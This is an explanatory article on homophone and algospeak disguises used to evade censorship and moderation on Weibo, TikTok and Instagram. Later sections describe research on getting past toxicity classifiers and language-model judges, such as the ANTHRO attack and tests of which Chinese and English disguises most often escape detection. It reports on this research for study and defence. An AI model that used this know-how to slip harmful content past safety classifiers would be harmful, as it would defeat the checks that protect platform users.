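In a second experiment, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues hired 22 native Chinese speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the disguised posts. Three people read each post, tried to identify the replaced words and guess the originals, and reported whether the content was difficult to understand. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three reported no difficulty.

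The readers were much less successful at recovering the hidden words. They guessed all the originals in only 30% of the 1,824 readings and at least half in 60%, even though the scoring accepted partial answers. Readers can evidently get the gist of a post from the words around the disguise. That may be enough for a complaint about food prices, but not for a post that disguises the name of the official it blames.

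The instructions made the task easier than ordinary reading by telling people that some words had been replaced with homophones. But the readers were seeing old posts by strangers, whereas a writer's followers would usually know the subject. Two of the three posts that confused most of their readers were about news from 2013 and had their most important words disguised. The third was a reply that was missing part of the conversation.

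### The cost of blocking every homophone

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also estimated how much work their method would cause for censors. They searched the 11,712,617 ordinary posts for the homophones and treated every match as a false alarm. The average was 5,510 matching posts per keyword. Scaled up to the whole site, this gives

5,510 ÷ 11,712,617 × 100,000,000 ≈ 47,000 false alarms a day.

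A censor who reads 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check the 47,000 posts a day that contain homophones of a single keyword. Covering all 422 keywords would mean checking almost 20 million posts a day, or 20% of all posts on Weibo.

The phrase "per keyword" is misleading, however. The published procedure counts the posts that contain any of a keyword's homophones and then divides by the number of homophones, usually 20, so 5,510 is an average for a single homophone. To cover all 20, censors would have to read about 940,000 posts a day for each keyword, which would take more than 300 hours. In this respect, the published estimate is about 20 times too low.

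The 20% total is also unreliable because it adds up the figures for all the keywords without removing duplicates, so a post that matches homophones of five keywords counts five times. With the corrected figure of 940,000, the same sum gives 397 million posts a day, four times as many as Weibo users wrote, so many posts must match homophones of several keywords. Blocking every homophone of one average keyword would stop about 0.9% of posts, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate what share a ban on all 8,400 homophones would stop.

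Censors can also avoid blocking or reading every match. Individual homophones probably differ widely from the averages, and censors could ban the ones that rarely occur in innocent posts. They could also check a match only if the rest of the post is about a sensitive subject. A platform could now have a language model read the matches first, if the model can understand disguised Chinese.

Even so, the estimate shows a difference between homophones and spam. A filter can't learn to block 背景 the way Graham's learned to block "V1agra", because most people who write 背景 simply mean "background".

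### Official action against homophones

Chinese authorities objected to wordplay before the Weibo study appeared. In November 2014 the broadcasting regulator announced a ban on puns, and officials warned of "cultural and linguistic chaos", according to Language Log's *Punning banned in China*. In July 2022 Weibo announced measures against homophones, variant characters and other deliberate "typos", as Radio Free Asia reported in *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words*.

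In October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Education ordered a national campaign to clean up the language on trending lists, home pages and recommended content. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the announcement, which lists the targets as distortions of the sound, form and meaning of words, invented jargon and obscure expressions. It doesn't mention homophones by name, but China Digital Times, a website that monitors Chinese censorship, included them among the targets.

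Many Weibo users replied that censorship had created the problem. "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead," one wrote in a comment that China Digital Times translated. Within days, many such comments had disappeared.

Censors looking for homophones may delete innocent posts. Michigan Public (2024) reported that censors deleted a blogger's question about how to clean a flask because the Chinese word for the flask sounds like the name of President Xi Jinping. They suspected a political joke, but the question could have been sincere.

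The authorities have since extended their efforts to schools, the language law and account names. A civil servant writing as 木须虫 (Muxuchong) reported that the Ministry of Education had told schools to avoid improper use of homophonic characters in formal writing and public settings. In December 2025, the standing committee of China's legislature revised the national language law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国国家通用语言文字法*, 2025) to require online publications, including games, to use standard Chinese as their basic form of expression. The revised law took effect on 1 January 2026.

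In June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a three-month campaign against misleading or abusive account names and profiles. In its notice, printed in 新京报's *中央网信办：即日起，开展为期3个月的“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动* (2026), it lists homophones, veiled words and emoji as ways of mocking or insulting people, and tells platforms to correct, mute, restrict or close offending accounts. Closing an account stops its owner from switching to another homophone there, but someone still has to recognise the first one.

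A month later the regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026), published a draft law against online abuse. The draft would require platforms to keep a library of typical features and examples of abuse, and to combine AI with human review to detect it. The articles on platforms' duties don't mention homophones, but the library could help platforms recognise disguises they have seen before.

Wordplay has continued despite these measures. In August 2026, Li, a media professor at Peking University, complained in *玩烂梗，会伤害到什么？* (李, 2026) about shopping centres whose Year of the Horse slogans punned on a swear word. Li wanted platforms to block vulgar wordplay and saw the new language law as the legal basis for doing so. In November, the magazine article *小心那些满口烂梗的人* (南风窗, 2026) described comment sections that readers have to decode. One of its examples is 玉玉症 (*yùyùzhèng*, literally "jade-jade illness"), a disguised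 form of 抑郁症 (*yìyùzhèng*, "depression"). Neither writer measured how common such words are, so their complaints don't show whether the campaigns have made them rarer.

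## Algospeak and how much disguise readers can follow

Weibo's users knew that the site blocked certain words, but people on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram often disguise words without knowing whether the platform restricts them. They write "unalive" for "kill", "panini" for "pandemic" and "yt" for "white". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

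The Indian news site The Quint traces algospeak to leetspeak, the 1980s practice of replacing letters with digits and symbols, which probably began as a way to get past text filters on internet bulletin boards. The word "algospeak" (from "algorithm") appeared around 2021 and became widely known in April 2022 through a Washington Post article by Taylor Lorenz, which Language Log's *Algospeak* quotes.

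Creators on TikTok had particular reason to worry about moderation. Most viewers find videos on the "For You" page, which an algorithm fills, so having followers doesn't guarantee an audience. If a video gets few views, its creator can't easily tell whether the algorithm suppressed it or people didn't like it.

### What TikTok users write

Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, studied how TikTok creators avoid words that moderation might penalise. Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Among the New Words*, list the seven kinds of disguise that the study identified. Some creators replace letters with symbols or whole words with emojis. Others build new words from familiar parts, as in "unalive", choose an unrelated word, or swap the first sounds of two words. In the remaining three kinds, which rely on sound or rhythm, creators alter a sound, respell a word as other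 words that sound like it, or pick a word with a similar rhythm and some of the same sounds, such as "hydrophobic" for "homophobic".

The best-known sound change is "seggs" for "sex". The "x" in "sex" stands for the sounds "k" and "s", which become "g" and "z" (spelled "ggs") when the vocal cords vibrate. "Seggs" sounds nearly the same as "sex", so readers can work it out by saying it aloud.

Sound-alike spellings are only a small part of algospeak. In June 2022, Klug, Steen and Yurechko compiled 70 well-known terms from news articles and social media posts. By a rough count, about ten of them are sound-alike spellings, such as "cue anon" for the conspiracy movement QAnon. Slightly more replace letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, and 21 use emojis. The list reflects what journalists and users had noticed, so it can't show how often people used each kind.

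Klug, Steen and Yurechko then searched TikTok for the terms, messaged 198 creators who had used them, and interviewed the 19 who agreed. These creators had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos about subjects such as sex education, books, pole dancing and LGBTQ+ life. Their paper, *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023), concludes that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties on harmless subjects but often gets in the way of good content.

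### How a respelling spreads and wears out

Creators either copied a term they had seen on TikTok or invented one after losing a video. A term can change again as it spreads. Some users wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read the symbol aloud as "dollar". A lesbian couple posted a video with the mispronunciation, and "le dollar bean" became a popular way for lesbian users to describe themselves (Calhoun, interviewed by Yates, 2024, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*).

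The creators said algospeak worked most of the time, and one put its success rate at 90%. But many thought TikTok's software eventually came to recognize a term, especially once it had spread beyond the community that invented it. One creator said TikTok could now detect "s3x", so people had to write "seggs". Another expected the software to recognize "seggs" too. Some therefore moved on to emojis and gestures, or whispered the sensitive word in the video.

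Algospeak resembles the contest between spammers and learned filters, in which a new misspelling worked until the filter had been trained on enough examples. One important difference is that spammers had no reason to keep using "V1agra" after filters recognised it, whereas an algospeak term can stay in use after it stops working as a disguise. TikTok users were still using "unalive" in 2024, although it had been in the newspapers for two years and anyone could find it with a keyword search.

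Such words survive partly because they acquire other uses. Calhoun and Fawcett found that creators used disguised words even when censorship was unlikely, to be funny, to comment on society or to show their political allegiance. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) adds that some users disguise words so that only certain people will understand them. Other users are just cautious. Hughes and colleagues describe people putting asterisks into harmless words, or disguising words on Tumblr, which they say doesn't monitor text. A respelling's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it still gets past a filter, or that it ever did.

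### How much of the feared moderation was real

A YouTube spokesperson said in BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that the platform does not work from a list of forbidden words, and Meta and TikTok gave similar answers. All three say they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published rules and always notify the user.

Social media platforms have suppressed content in ways they didn't publicise. In 2019, leaked documents showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok said this was a blunt measure against bullying that it no longer used. The BBC and Human Rights Watch separately found that Facebook and Instagram had restricted Palestinian users and content after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Meta acknowledged mistakes but denied suppressing anyone deliberately. Between 2023 and 2025, it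 openly limited the reach of political content.

These cases justify some distrust, but they don't show that filters were reacting to particular words. A different spelling wouldn't have helped someone moderators were suppressing for their appearance.

The most direct evidence about words comes from the searches for the 70 terms. Three of the terms returned no videos, only a reminder of TikTok's rules or the number of a crisis hotline. All three were sound-alike spellings: "ouid" for "weed", a respelling of "suicide", and a longer phrase containing that respelling. TikTok had therefore restricted searches for at least a few respellings by June 2022, but this doesn't show how it treated videos that contained them.

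The creators' experiences are harder to interpret. One said that TikTok hid a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times and showed it on the eleventh attempt, after the creator had used a lot of algospeak. The new wording may have made the difference, or the eleventh review may have gone better for some other reason. Unlike the Weibo researchers, the creators did not submit matched original and disguised versions. Another participant had discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code.

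In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant protests against immigration raids. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. Aleksic thinks the code made the videos more popular because viewers enjoyed knowing what it meant. Their success then convinced people that plain descriptions must have been censored.

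Outsiders can't check most of these beliefs. Calhoun told Yates that no public statistics exist on TikTok's moderation practices. TikTok does publish totals: it removed 150 million videos between July and September 2024, including 120 million that automated systems had flagged. But the totals don't show how often a single word led to a removal. Platforms refuse to disclose how their recommendation systems work, saying that spammers would exploit the information. The EFF, a digital rights group, replies that a good security system should work even if an adversary understands it.

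Many users who feared moderation had no harmful purpose. One of the 19 creators made educational videos about sexual assault and said that TikTok had removed one for bullying because it contained the word "harassment". Others wrote "blink in lio" simply to say "link in bio". Calhoun found that the users who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. The interviews can't show what share of all algospeak is harmless, because the researchers excluded videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism when recruiting participants.

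### Respelled tags on Instagram

Instagram blocked searches for some tags that people used to promote eating disorders, and users responded by misspelling the tags. Researchers could therefore study respellings of words that a platform had actually restricted.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analysed more than two million Instagram posts from this community and found that respelled tags became more common over time. The respellings in the title drift one and then two edits from "anorexia", but all three tags have the Soundex code A562, so a filter that compared them by sound would have matched them all.

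The earlier study by Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined what people posted under the respelled tags. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), these posts discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the larger community. The university's headline adds that banning words "makes it worse", but this comparison alone can't establish that, because the people who learned the new tags may already have been the most unwell or the most committed to the community.

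The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and using the results page to link to organisations that offer help. Instagram could also suggest terms related to recovery instead of similar tags. This would remove one reason to respell the tags and would reach people searching for the original word.

### The cost of being harder to read

Disguising a word risks losing readers who don't recognize it. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several videos about Epstein. Pearlman told BBC News that much of the audience wouldn't know who the name referred to.

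Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They borrow the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and bystanders who overhear. In algospeak, the bystander is the moderation software.

In the model, d stands for the amount of disguise, such as the number of changed words. The share of readers who understand the message follows a logistic curve, which starts high, falls slowly, then steeply, and levels off near zero:

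U(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

The number α sets how steeply the curve falls, and β is its midpoint, the amount of disguise at which half the readers understand the message. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 3 for players on the quiz site. Then 88% of them understand a message with one changed word, 50% understand one with three, and 12% understand one with five. A group that shares more background knowledge can follow more disguise, so its β is higher.

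The chance that the software detects the message, D(d), also falls as the disguise increases. The writer does best at the amount of disguise that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d)),

the share of readers who understand multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.

The best score depends heavily on whether the classifier's curve or the readers' curve falls first. If the quiz site's classifier has a curve as steep as the readers', with its midpoint at two changed words, the player does best by changing two or three words, which gives a score of about 0.37. If the classifier's midpoint is five, the best possible score is only about 0.07, at four changed words, because most of the other players can no longer read a message by the time it has a reasonable chance of escaping the classifier.

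### Seven disguises and seven models

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing common misinformation about COVID-19. They kept only statements that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified as misinformation. They also used GPT-4o to identify the six words in each sentence that mattered most to that classification. A researcher then disguised each sentence by hand, starting with the most important word, to produce versions with about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the sentence changed.

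The researcher did this separately for seven kinds of disguise from a taxonomy that Fillies and a colleague had based on the earlier list of 70 terms. The test set contained 700 disguised statements, one for each combination of 20 sentences, five levels and seven kinds.

Seven language models then acted as detectors, judging whether each statement contained misinformation. The researchers took the majority verdict of three attempts. The same models also acted as readers by trying to restore each disguised word, and a statement counted as understood if the restored words were at least 95% similar to the originals.

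For GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, the fitted curves had these midpoints:

| Disguise | Changes before half the statements escaped detection | Changes before the model understood only half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Spelling changed into another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Phonetic changes | 5.2 | Not reached |
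| Spelling changed into a non-word | Not reached | Not reached |

Code words fooled the detector fastest. At the fourth level, 80% of the statements with code words escaped detection, since a sentence about teapots makes no false claim about vaccines unless the reader knows what "teapot" stands for. But GPT-4o mini often failed to decode the statements too, restoring the original in only 40% of cases after a single code word.

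Phonetic changes, such as "Kovit" for "Covid", had the opposite effect. GPT-4o mini could usually restore the original words even at the highest level, but it also kept detecting most of the statements. The midpoint of 5.2 lies slightly beyond the five levels in the experiment, so it comes from extending the fitted curve. A second set of estimates in the same paper gives 5.0 for phonetic changes and 3.7 for code words, a smaller gap but the same order.

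The other models showed the same contrast. All of them missed half the statements after fewer than four code words. With phonetic changes, five of the seven, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, still caught more than half at the highest level. Fillies and colleagues explain that phonetic changes resemble ordinary spelling mistakes, which language models encounter often. Tsuji and colleagues likewise found that models usually cope with a typo in an important word.

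Readers and a capable detector can easily recover the intended word from a sound-alike spelling, because the sound is a clue. A code word gives no such clue, so neither the detector nor a reader who hasn't heard of it can understand it. If a writer explains the code to a large audience, the people who run the detector can learn it too. Hughes and colleagues quote the scholar Kari Nixon on the use of "camping" to mean travelling to get an abortion: "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is."

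In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, the audience development manager of Deutsche Welle, a German broadcaster that publishes in 32 languages, says its TikTok team mainly alters words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. The team avoids euphemisms and substitute words because they can be specific to one language, culture or group.

A sound-alike spelling can work as a disguise even when it is easy to recover. On the fitted curve, about 46% of the phonetically altered statements get past GPT-4o mini at the fifth level, though the model can still restore most of the words. About 61% of statements with three code words get past it, but it can interpret almost none of them. By the formula above, phonetic changes are the better disguise when readers don't know the code and the detector is no better than GPT-4o mini. They would do even better against a simple word list.

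The result also shows that a model may restore a disguised word when asked and still fail to detect the statement that contains it. The reverse happened with emojis. GPT-4o mini detected most of the statements with two or three emojis although it couldn't restore the missing words, presumably because the rest of the sentence was enough to identify the statement.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

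The logistic curve fits the phonetic results poorly for most of the models. Fillies and colleagues measured the fit with adjusted R², which is 1 if the curve passes through every point and zero or below if it does no better than a flat line. For detection, the adjusted R² for phonetic changes was 0.99 with GPT-4o mini and 0.89 with Qwen, but no more than 0.35 with the other five models. For understanding, it was no more than 0.39 with any model.

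The curves fit poorly partly because the phonetic changes had so little effect. If a model detects nearly everything at every level, there is no steep drop for the curve to fit. The poor fit is therefore consistent with phonetic changes being weak disguises, but it makes the exact midpoints unreliable. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the estimated midpoint for understanding phonetic changes is about minus one, which would mean that the model understood fewer than half the statements before they were disguised.

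Another reason for doubt is that the paper's midpoints for understanding are identical to four decimal places for Mistral and Qwen on five of the seven disguises. That would be a remarkable coincidence for two different models, so the researchers may have mixed up some of the data. If the figures are right, both models fail to understand half the phonetically altered statements after about three changes, which means even sound-alike spellings are hard for some models to read.

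All the statements were in English and concerned COVID-19. People who write algospeak may also disguise words differently from a researcher working through a list. The test sentences favoured GPT-4o, because they were chosen only from those it had already classified correctly.

The experiment's largest gap is that it had no human readers. A model given a code word in a single sentence lacks the shared history that lets a TikTok community understand "le dollar bean" at once, so the experiment probably underestimates how well code words work among people who know them. The 95% test may also be the wrong standard for understanding, since most of the Weibo readers could follow a disguised post without recovering all its hidden words, and a model that did the same would have failed.

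## How sound-alike spellings get past toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a safety classifier trained to recognise insults, threats and hate speech. News sites and social media platforms use them to screen comments.

### How a new spelling changes the score

A simple classifier could add up a number for each token and convert the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the quiz site uses one and blocks any message that scores above 50%. The classifier starts every message at −1.5, adds 2 for "capital" and adds 1 for "of France is". The total is 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%, so the site blocks the message.

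If the player writes "capitall", the classifier receives "capit" and "all" instead. "Capit" rarely appeared in the training messages, and "all" appeared in messages of every kind, so together they might add only 0.3. The total falls to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, just low enough for the message to get through.

"Capitol" works better than the misspelling because it adds evidence that the message is harmless, as well as removing the evidence from the original word. If the training messages with "Capitol" were mostly harmless ones about Washington, the classifier might subtract 1 for it, lowering the probability to 18%.

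Better classifiers use the context around each word, so they could learn that "the capitol of France" is odd. Many of them use BERT, a language model for analysing text that Google released in 2018, or RoBERTa, a variant that Facebook released a year later. But if disguises are rare in the labelled comments, even these models have few examples from which to learn to treat an odd word as a warning.

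### An attack built from real respellings

Le and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa in 2022 with an attack called ANTHRO, which uses only spellings that people have actually written. They searched about 18 million texts, including tweets, search queries and comments from Wikipedia and Reddit, and extracted more than 600,000 variants of English words.

ANTHRO groups the variants by sound with Soundex++, the researchers' modified version of Soundex, which has several levels. Level 0 works like ordinary Soundex, keeping a word's first letter and converting the rest to a numeric code. Level 1 keeps the first two letters, level 2 the first three, and so on. At level 1, "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630, but "week" becomes WE200 and "wish" becomes WI200, so the extra letter distinguishes the two words.

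The program stores all the words in a hash table, which lets it look up a code and immediately get every word with that code. It then discards words more than a set number of edits away from the original. "Dirrrty" is two edits from "dirty", so a limit of two keeps it and a limit of one removes it. A higher level and a lower limit yield fewer variants, but a larger share of them preserve the meaning. Le and colleagues used level 1 and a limit of one edit for the attack. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that the method still produces some false matches, such as "maim" and "mam".

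To attack a sentence, ANTHRO first ranks the words by how much they affect the classifier's label. It replaces the most influential word with the variant that lowers the classifier's confidence most, then repeats this with the next word until the label changes or no words remain.

Le and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The classifiers reached F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.97 on undisguised text. The table gives the attack success rates against the classifiers without added defences. TextBugger is an older attack that makes typos by rule, such as by swapping nearby letters.

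| Task | ANTHRO on BERT | TextBugger on BERT | ANTHRO on RoBERTa | TextBugger on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 72% | 76% | 84% | 77% |
| Hate speech | 82% | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| Cyberbullying | 71% | 78% | 78% | 72% |

The higher rates of 83% and 91% in the paper's abstract are for a combination of ANTHRO and TextBugger, against classifiers with normalisation.

Not all of ANTHRO's success comes from sound. The version of BERT tested ignored capitalization and RoBERTa did not, so a variant like "democRATs" could affect only RoBERTa. The collection also contains spellings with look-alike characters. The figures therefore measure how well human-made disguises work in general, and the share due to phonetic respelling is unknown.

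TextBugger did slightly better than ANTHRO against BERT, but its typos were harder to read. Le and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers and professional annotators pairs of disguised texts, one from each attack. Both groups found that ANTHRO's texts kept the original meaning better and looked more like human writing. For example, ANTHRO turned "garbage" into "gaarbage", while TextBugger turned it into "garage". Some annotators recognised ANTHRO's spellings from Reddit or YouTube.

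The researchers also generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for those variants in 34 million comments on news sites. They found 56% of ANTHRO's variants and 7% of TextBugger's. ANTHRO had an advantage because its variants came from the web, but TextBugger's low figure suggests that rule-generated typos are a poor model of what people write.

### The Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is the Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Other companies' software sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score. The New York Times, Reddit and the comment service Disqus have used it.

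Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. It scored 0.95 on the originals, 0.90 when human-written variants replaced a quarter of the words at random, and 0.82 when they replaced half. The score fell to 0.12 against the combination of ANTHRO and TextBugger. Le and colleagues call these figures precision, but because all 200 comments were toxic, the figures must be recall, the share of toxic comments that Perspective caught.

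The gap between 0.82 and 0.12 mostly reflects how hard the attacker tries. Random replacement often disguises a word that doesn't affect the classifier's score. The full attack finds the words that do and tries one spelling after another, which requires access to the score. Someone who posts a comment usually knows which word is offensive but can't test dozens of spellings of it.

*NoisyHate* comes closer to that situation. Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from a public dataset and replaced only the most influential word in each with a human-written variant, without searching for the variant that worked best. Mechanical Turk workers checked whether the new spelling was a plausible substitute, and 1,339 comments remained. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the originals and 67.2% of the disguised versions. The next best classifier, based on BERT, caught 55.7% of the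 disguised versions. Perspective therefore caught about a sixth fewer comments when one word was changed, a much smaller drop than the full attack suggests.

These variants mostly repeat letters, leave letters out, use symbols or change capitals. Repeated letters and changed capitals hardly affect the pronunciation, but few of the variants swap a letter for one that sounds the same, as "kapital" does.

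Perspective also improved over time. In an attack published in 2017, doubling one letter of a mild insult cut a sentence's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues submitted the same altered sentence in 2022, it scored 0.88. However, new spellings written by people still got past the service.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these tests, because Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. A platform can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment is offensive.

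### Language models as judges of Chinese

Most language models kept detecting English respellings such as "Kovit" in the experiment by Fillies and colleagues. Chinese is a harder test.

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary to replace 30% of the characters in each of 4,582 Chinese posts, half of them offensive, with homophones. They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts. GPT-4o's score fell more, from 0.796 to 0.727 with instructions in Chinese, but stayed clearly above that of a BERT classifier trained on Chinese comments, which fell from 0.625 to 0.582.

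The score for a simple word list fell from 0.300 to 0.003. The second figure can't be a true macro F1, because a filter that flags nothing would score about 0.33 on a set that is half offensive. A large drop is still plausible, since exact matching finds nothing once the listed words are respelled.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, compared homophones with seven other disguises. They started with 2,533 toxic sentences, used GPT-4o-mini to find the toxic words in each, and disguised those words automatically. Four native speakers rated the readability of the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3. Nine language models then judged the rest. The detection rates below are averages across these models when instructed in Chinese.

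| Disguise | Share detected | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | |
| Traditional characters | 90% | 4.5 |
| Full pinyin | 79% | 4.4 |
| Characters in a different order | 77% | 3.8 |
| Emojis | 74% | 3.9 |
| Characters split into parts | 69% | 3.5 |
| Similar-looking characters | 69% | 3.7 |
| First letters of the pinyin | 57% | 3.5 |
| Homophones | 51% | 4.2 |

Homophones were the hardest disguise for the models, though one of the easiest for people. English respellings gave models less trouble, probably because a spelling like "Kovit" has no meaning except as a stand-in for another word, while a Chinese homophone already has a meaning of its own. For example, GPT-4o found nothing toxic in a sentence that called someone a traitor using two characters that literally mean "Korean arrow".

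Full pinyin is a much weaker disguise because it spells out the syllables, and Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence. The first letter of each syllable alone is ambiguous, since "sr" could stand for *shēngrì* ("birthday") or *shārén* ("to kill someone").

DeepSeek-V3 detected 39% of the toxic sentences disguised with homophones, while Qwen-turbo detected 68%. GPT-4o detected 49% of them when Yang and colleagues gave it instructions in Chinese, but only 21% when they gave similar instructions in English. On undisguised sentences, its detection rate was only four percentage points lower with the English instructions.

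### Five hundred real posts

A program chose the disguises in both of these Chinese datasets. People are less predictable. They use near-homophones with a different tone or a slightly different consonant, and they mix methods within a word. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) therefore collected PCR-ToxiCN, a set of 500 real comments from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote).

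Each of the 500 comments contains at least one sound-alike replacement, but only half are offensive. The other half contain playful spellings or typing errors, so a model can't succeed by flagging every odd spelling. Three native speakers labelled the comments independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers left out comments that were unclear without context.

The researchers divided the replacements into four kinds. In 352 comments, the writer replaced Chinese characters with others that sound the same or similar. Another 87 used Latin letters, and 32 used digits, as when people write "88" (*bābā*) for "bye-bye". The remaining 29 combined these methods.

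Guo and colleagues asked seven models whether each comment was offensive. Two, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, were trained to reason before answering. The other five answered directly in the first test and were told to reason step by step in the second. The table shows four of the seven.

| Model | Offensive posts missed (of 250) | False alarms (of 250) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
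| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.672 |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 0.808 | 0.572 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 0.795 | 0.588 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 132 | 15 | 0.887 | 0.472 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.948 | 0.436 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 157 | 6 | 0.939 | 0.372 | 0.533 |

Even the best model, o3-mini, missed 46% of the offensive comments. Every model in the table had much higher precision than recall, which means the models often missed insults but rarely flagged harmless wordplay as offensive.

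GPT-4o's high precision depends partly on the even split between offensive and harmless comments. It caught 43.6% of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones (2.4%). If only 50 in every 1,000 comments with sound-alike spellings were offensive, it would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones, so its precision would be a little under 50%.

Guo and colleagues broke down four models' results by type of replacement, and all four did worst on character swaps. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.57 on character swaps, compared with 0.89 on Latin letters, 0.74 on digits and 0.88 on mixed replacements. The scores for digits and mixed replacements are unreliable because they rest on only 13 and 18 offensive comments.

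The good result for Latin letters seems to conflict with the nine-model benchmark, in which the first letters of the pinyin were almost as hard for models as homophones. One likely reason is that people on RedNote tend to use abbreviations their readers already know, and those abbreviations may have been in the models' training data. Yang and colleagues' program abbreviated any toxic word it found, whether or not anyone had written it that way. Guo and colleagues' Latin-letter category also includes words spelled out in full.

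### When reasoning made detection worse

Instructions to reason step by step, which often improve a language model's answers, here lowered the F1 scores of all five models without reasoning training. Qwen2.5-72B's false alarms fell from 38 to 15, but it missed 28 more offensive comments. GPT-4o missed 16 more, and its false alarms didn't fall.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a comment that means "This building is sheltered from the wind" as written, but "This idiot has gone crazy" when read aloud with slightly different tones. GPT-4o described it as an ordinary statement with no insults or personal attacks, and reported finding no homophones or symbols with an offensive second meaning. Qwen2.5-32B reasoned similarly and added that a building can give shelter from the wind.

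Both models reasoned from the written sentence, so each step confirmed that it was harmless. Neither wrote out the pronunciation, the one step that could have exposed the insult. GPT-4o considered homophones, but apparently looked for them only in the written text. In a later test, the researchers supplied the pinyin, which improved GPT-4o's score.

The two models with reasoning training had the best F1 scores, so reasoning isn't harmful in itself. But they beat Qwen2.5-72B without reasoning by only about 0.01, which is too little to show that the training helped.

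### Tests on the models of 2026

Newer models still make mistakes with disguised Chinese, although the best can decode much of it. Some Chinese-speaking customers disguise complaints in Google Maps restaurant reviews to hide them from the owner and from translation software. For example, *bù hǎo chī* (不好吃, "not tasty"), spoken quickly, sounds like *bào chī* (报吃, "newspaper eat"), so a customer can write "Newspaper eat" in English. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested whether models could detect reviews with these harmless disguises. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 score of 0.78, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.77 and GPT-5-mini 0.74.

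The same study partly supports the idea that real words make better disguises. DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 score for identifying the type of disguise was 0.47 for homophones that are real expressions, such as 炒鸡 (*chǎojī*, "fried chicken") for 超级 (*chāojí*, "super"). It was 0.59 for those that aren't, such as 灰常 (*huīcháng*) for 非常 (*fēicháng*, "very"). But GPT-5-mini's errors in predicting customers' star ratings were smaller for the real expressions. A model can evidently fail to recognize the disguise and still infer the customer's opinion from the rest of the review.

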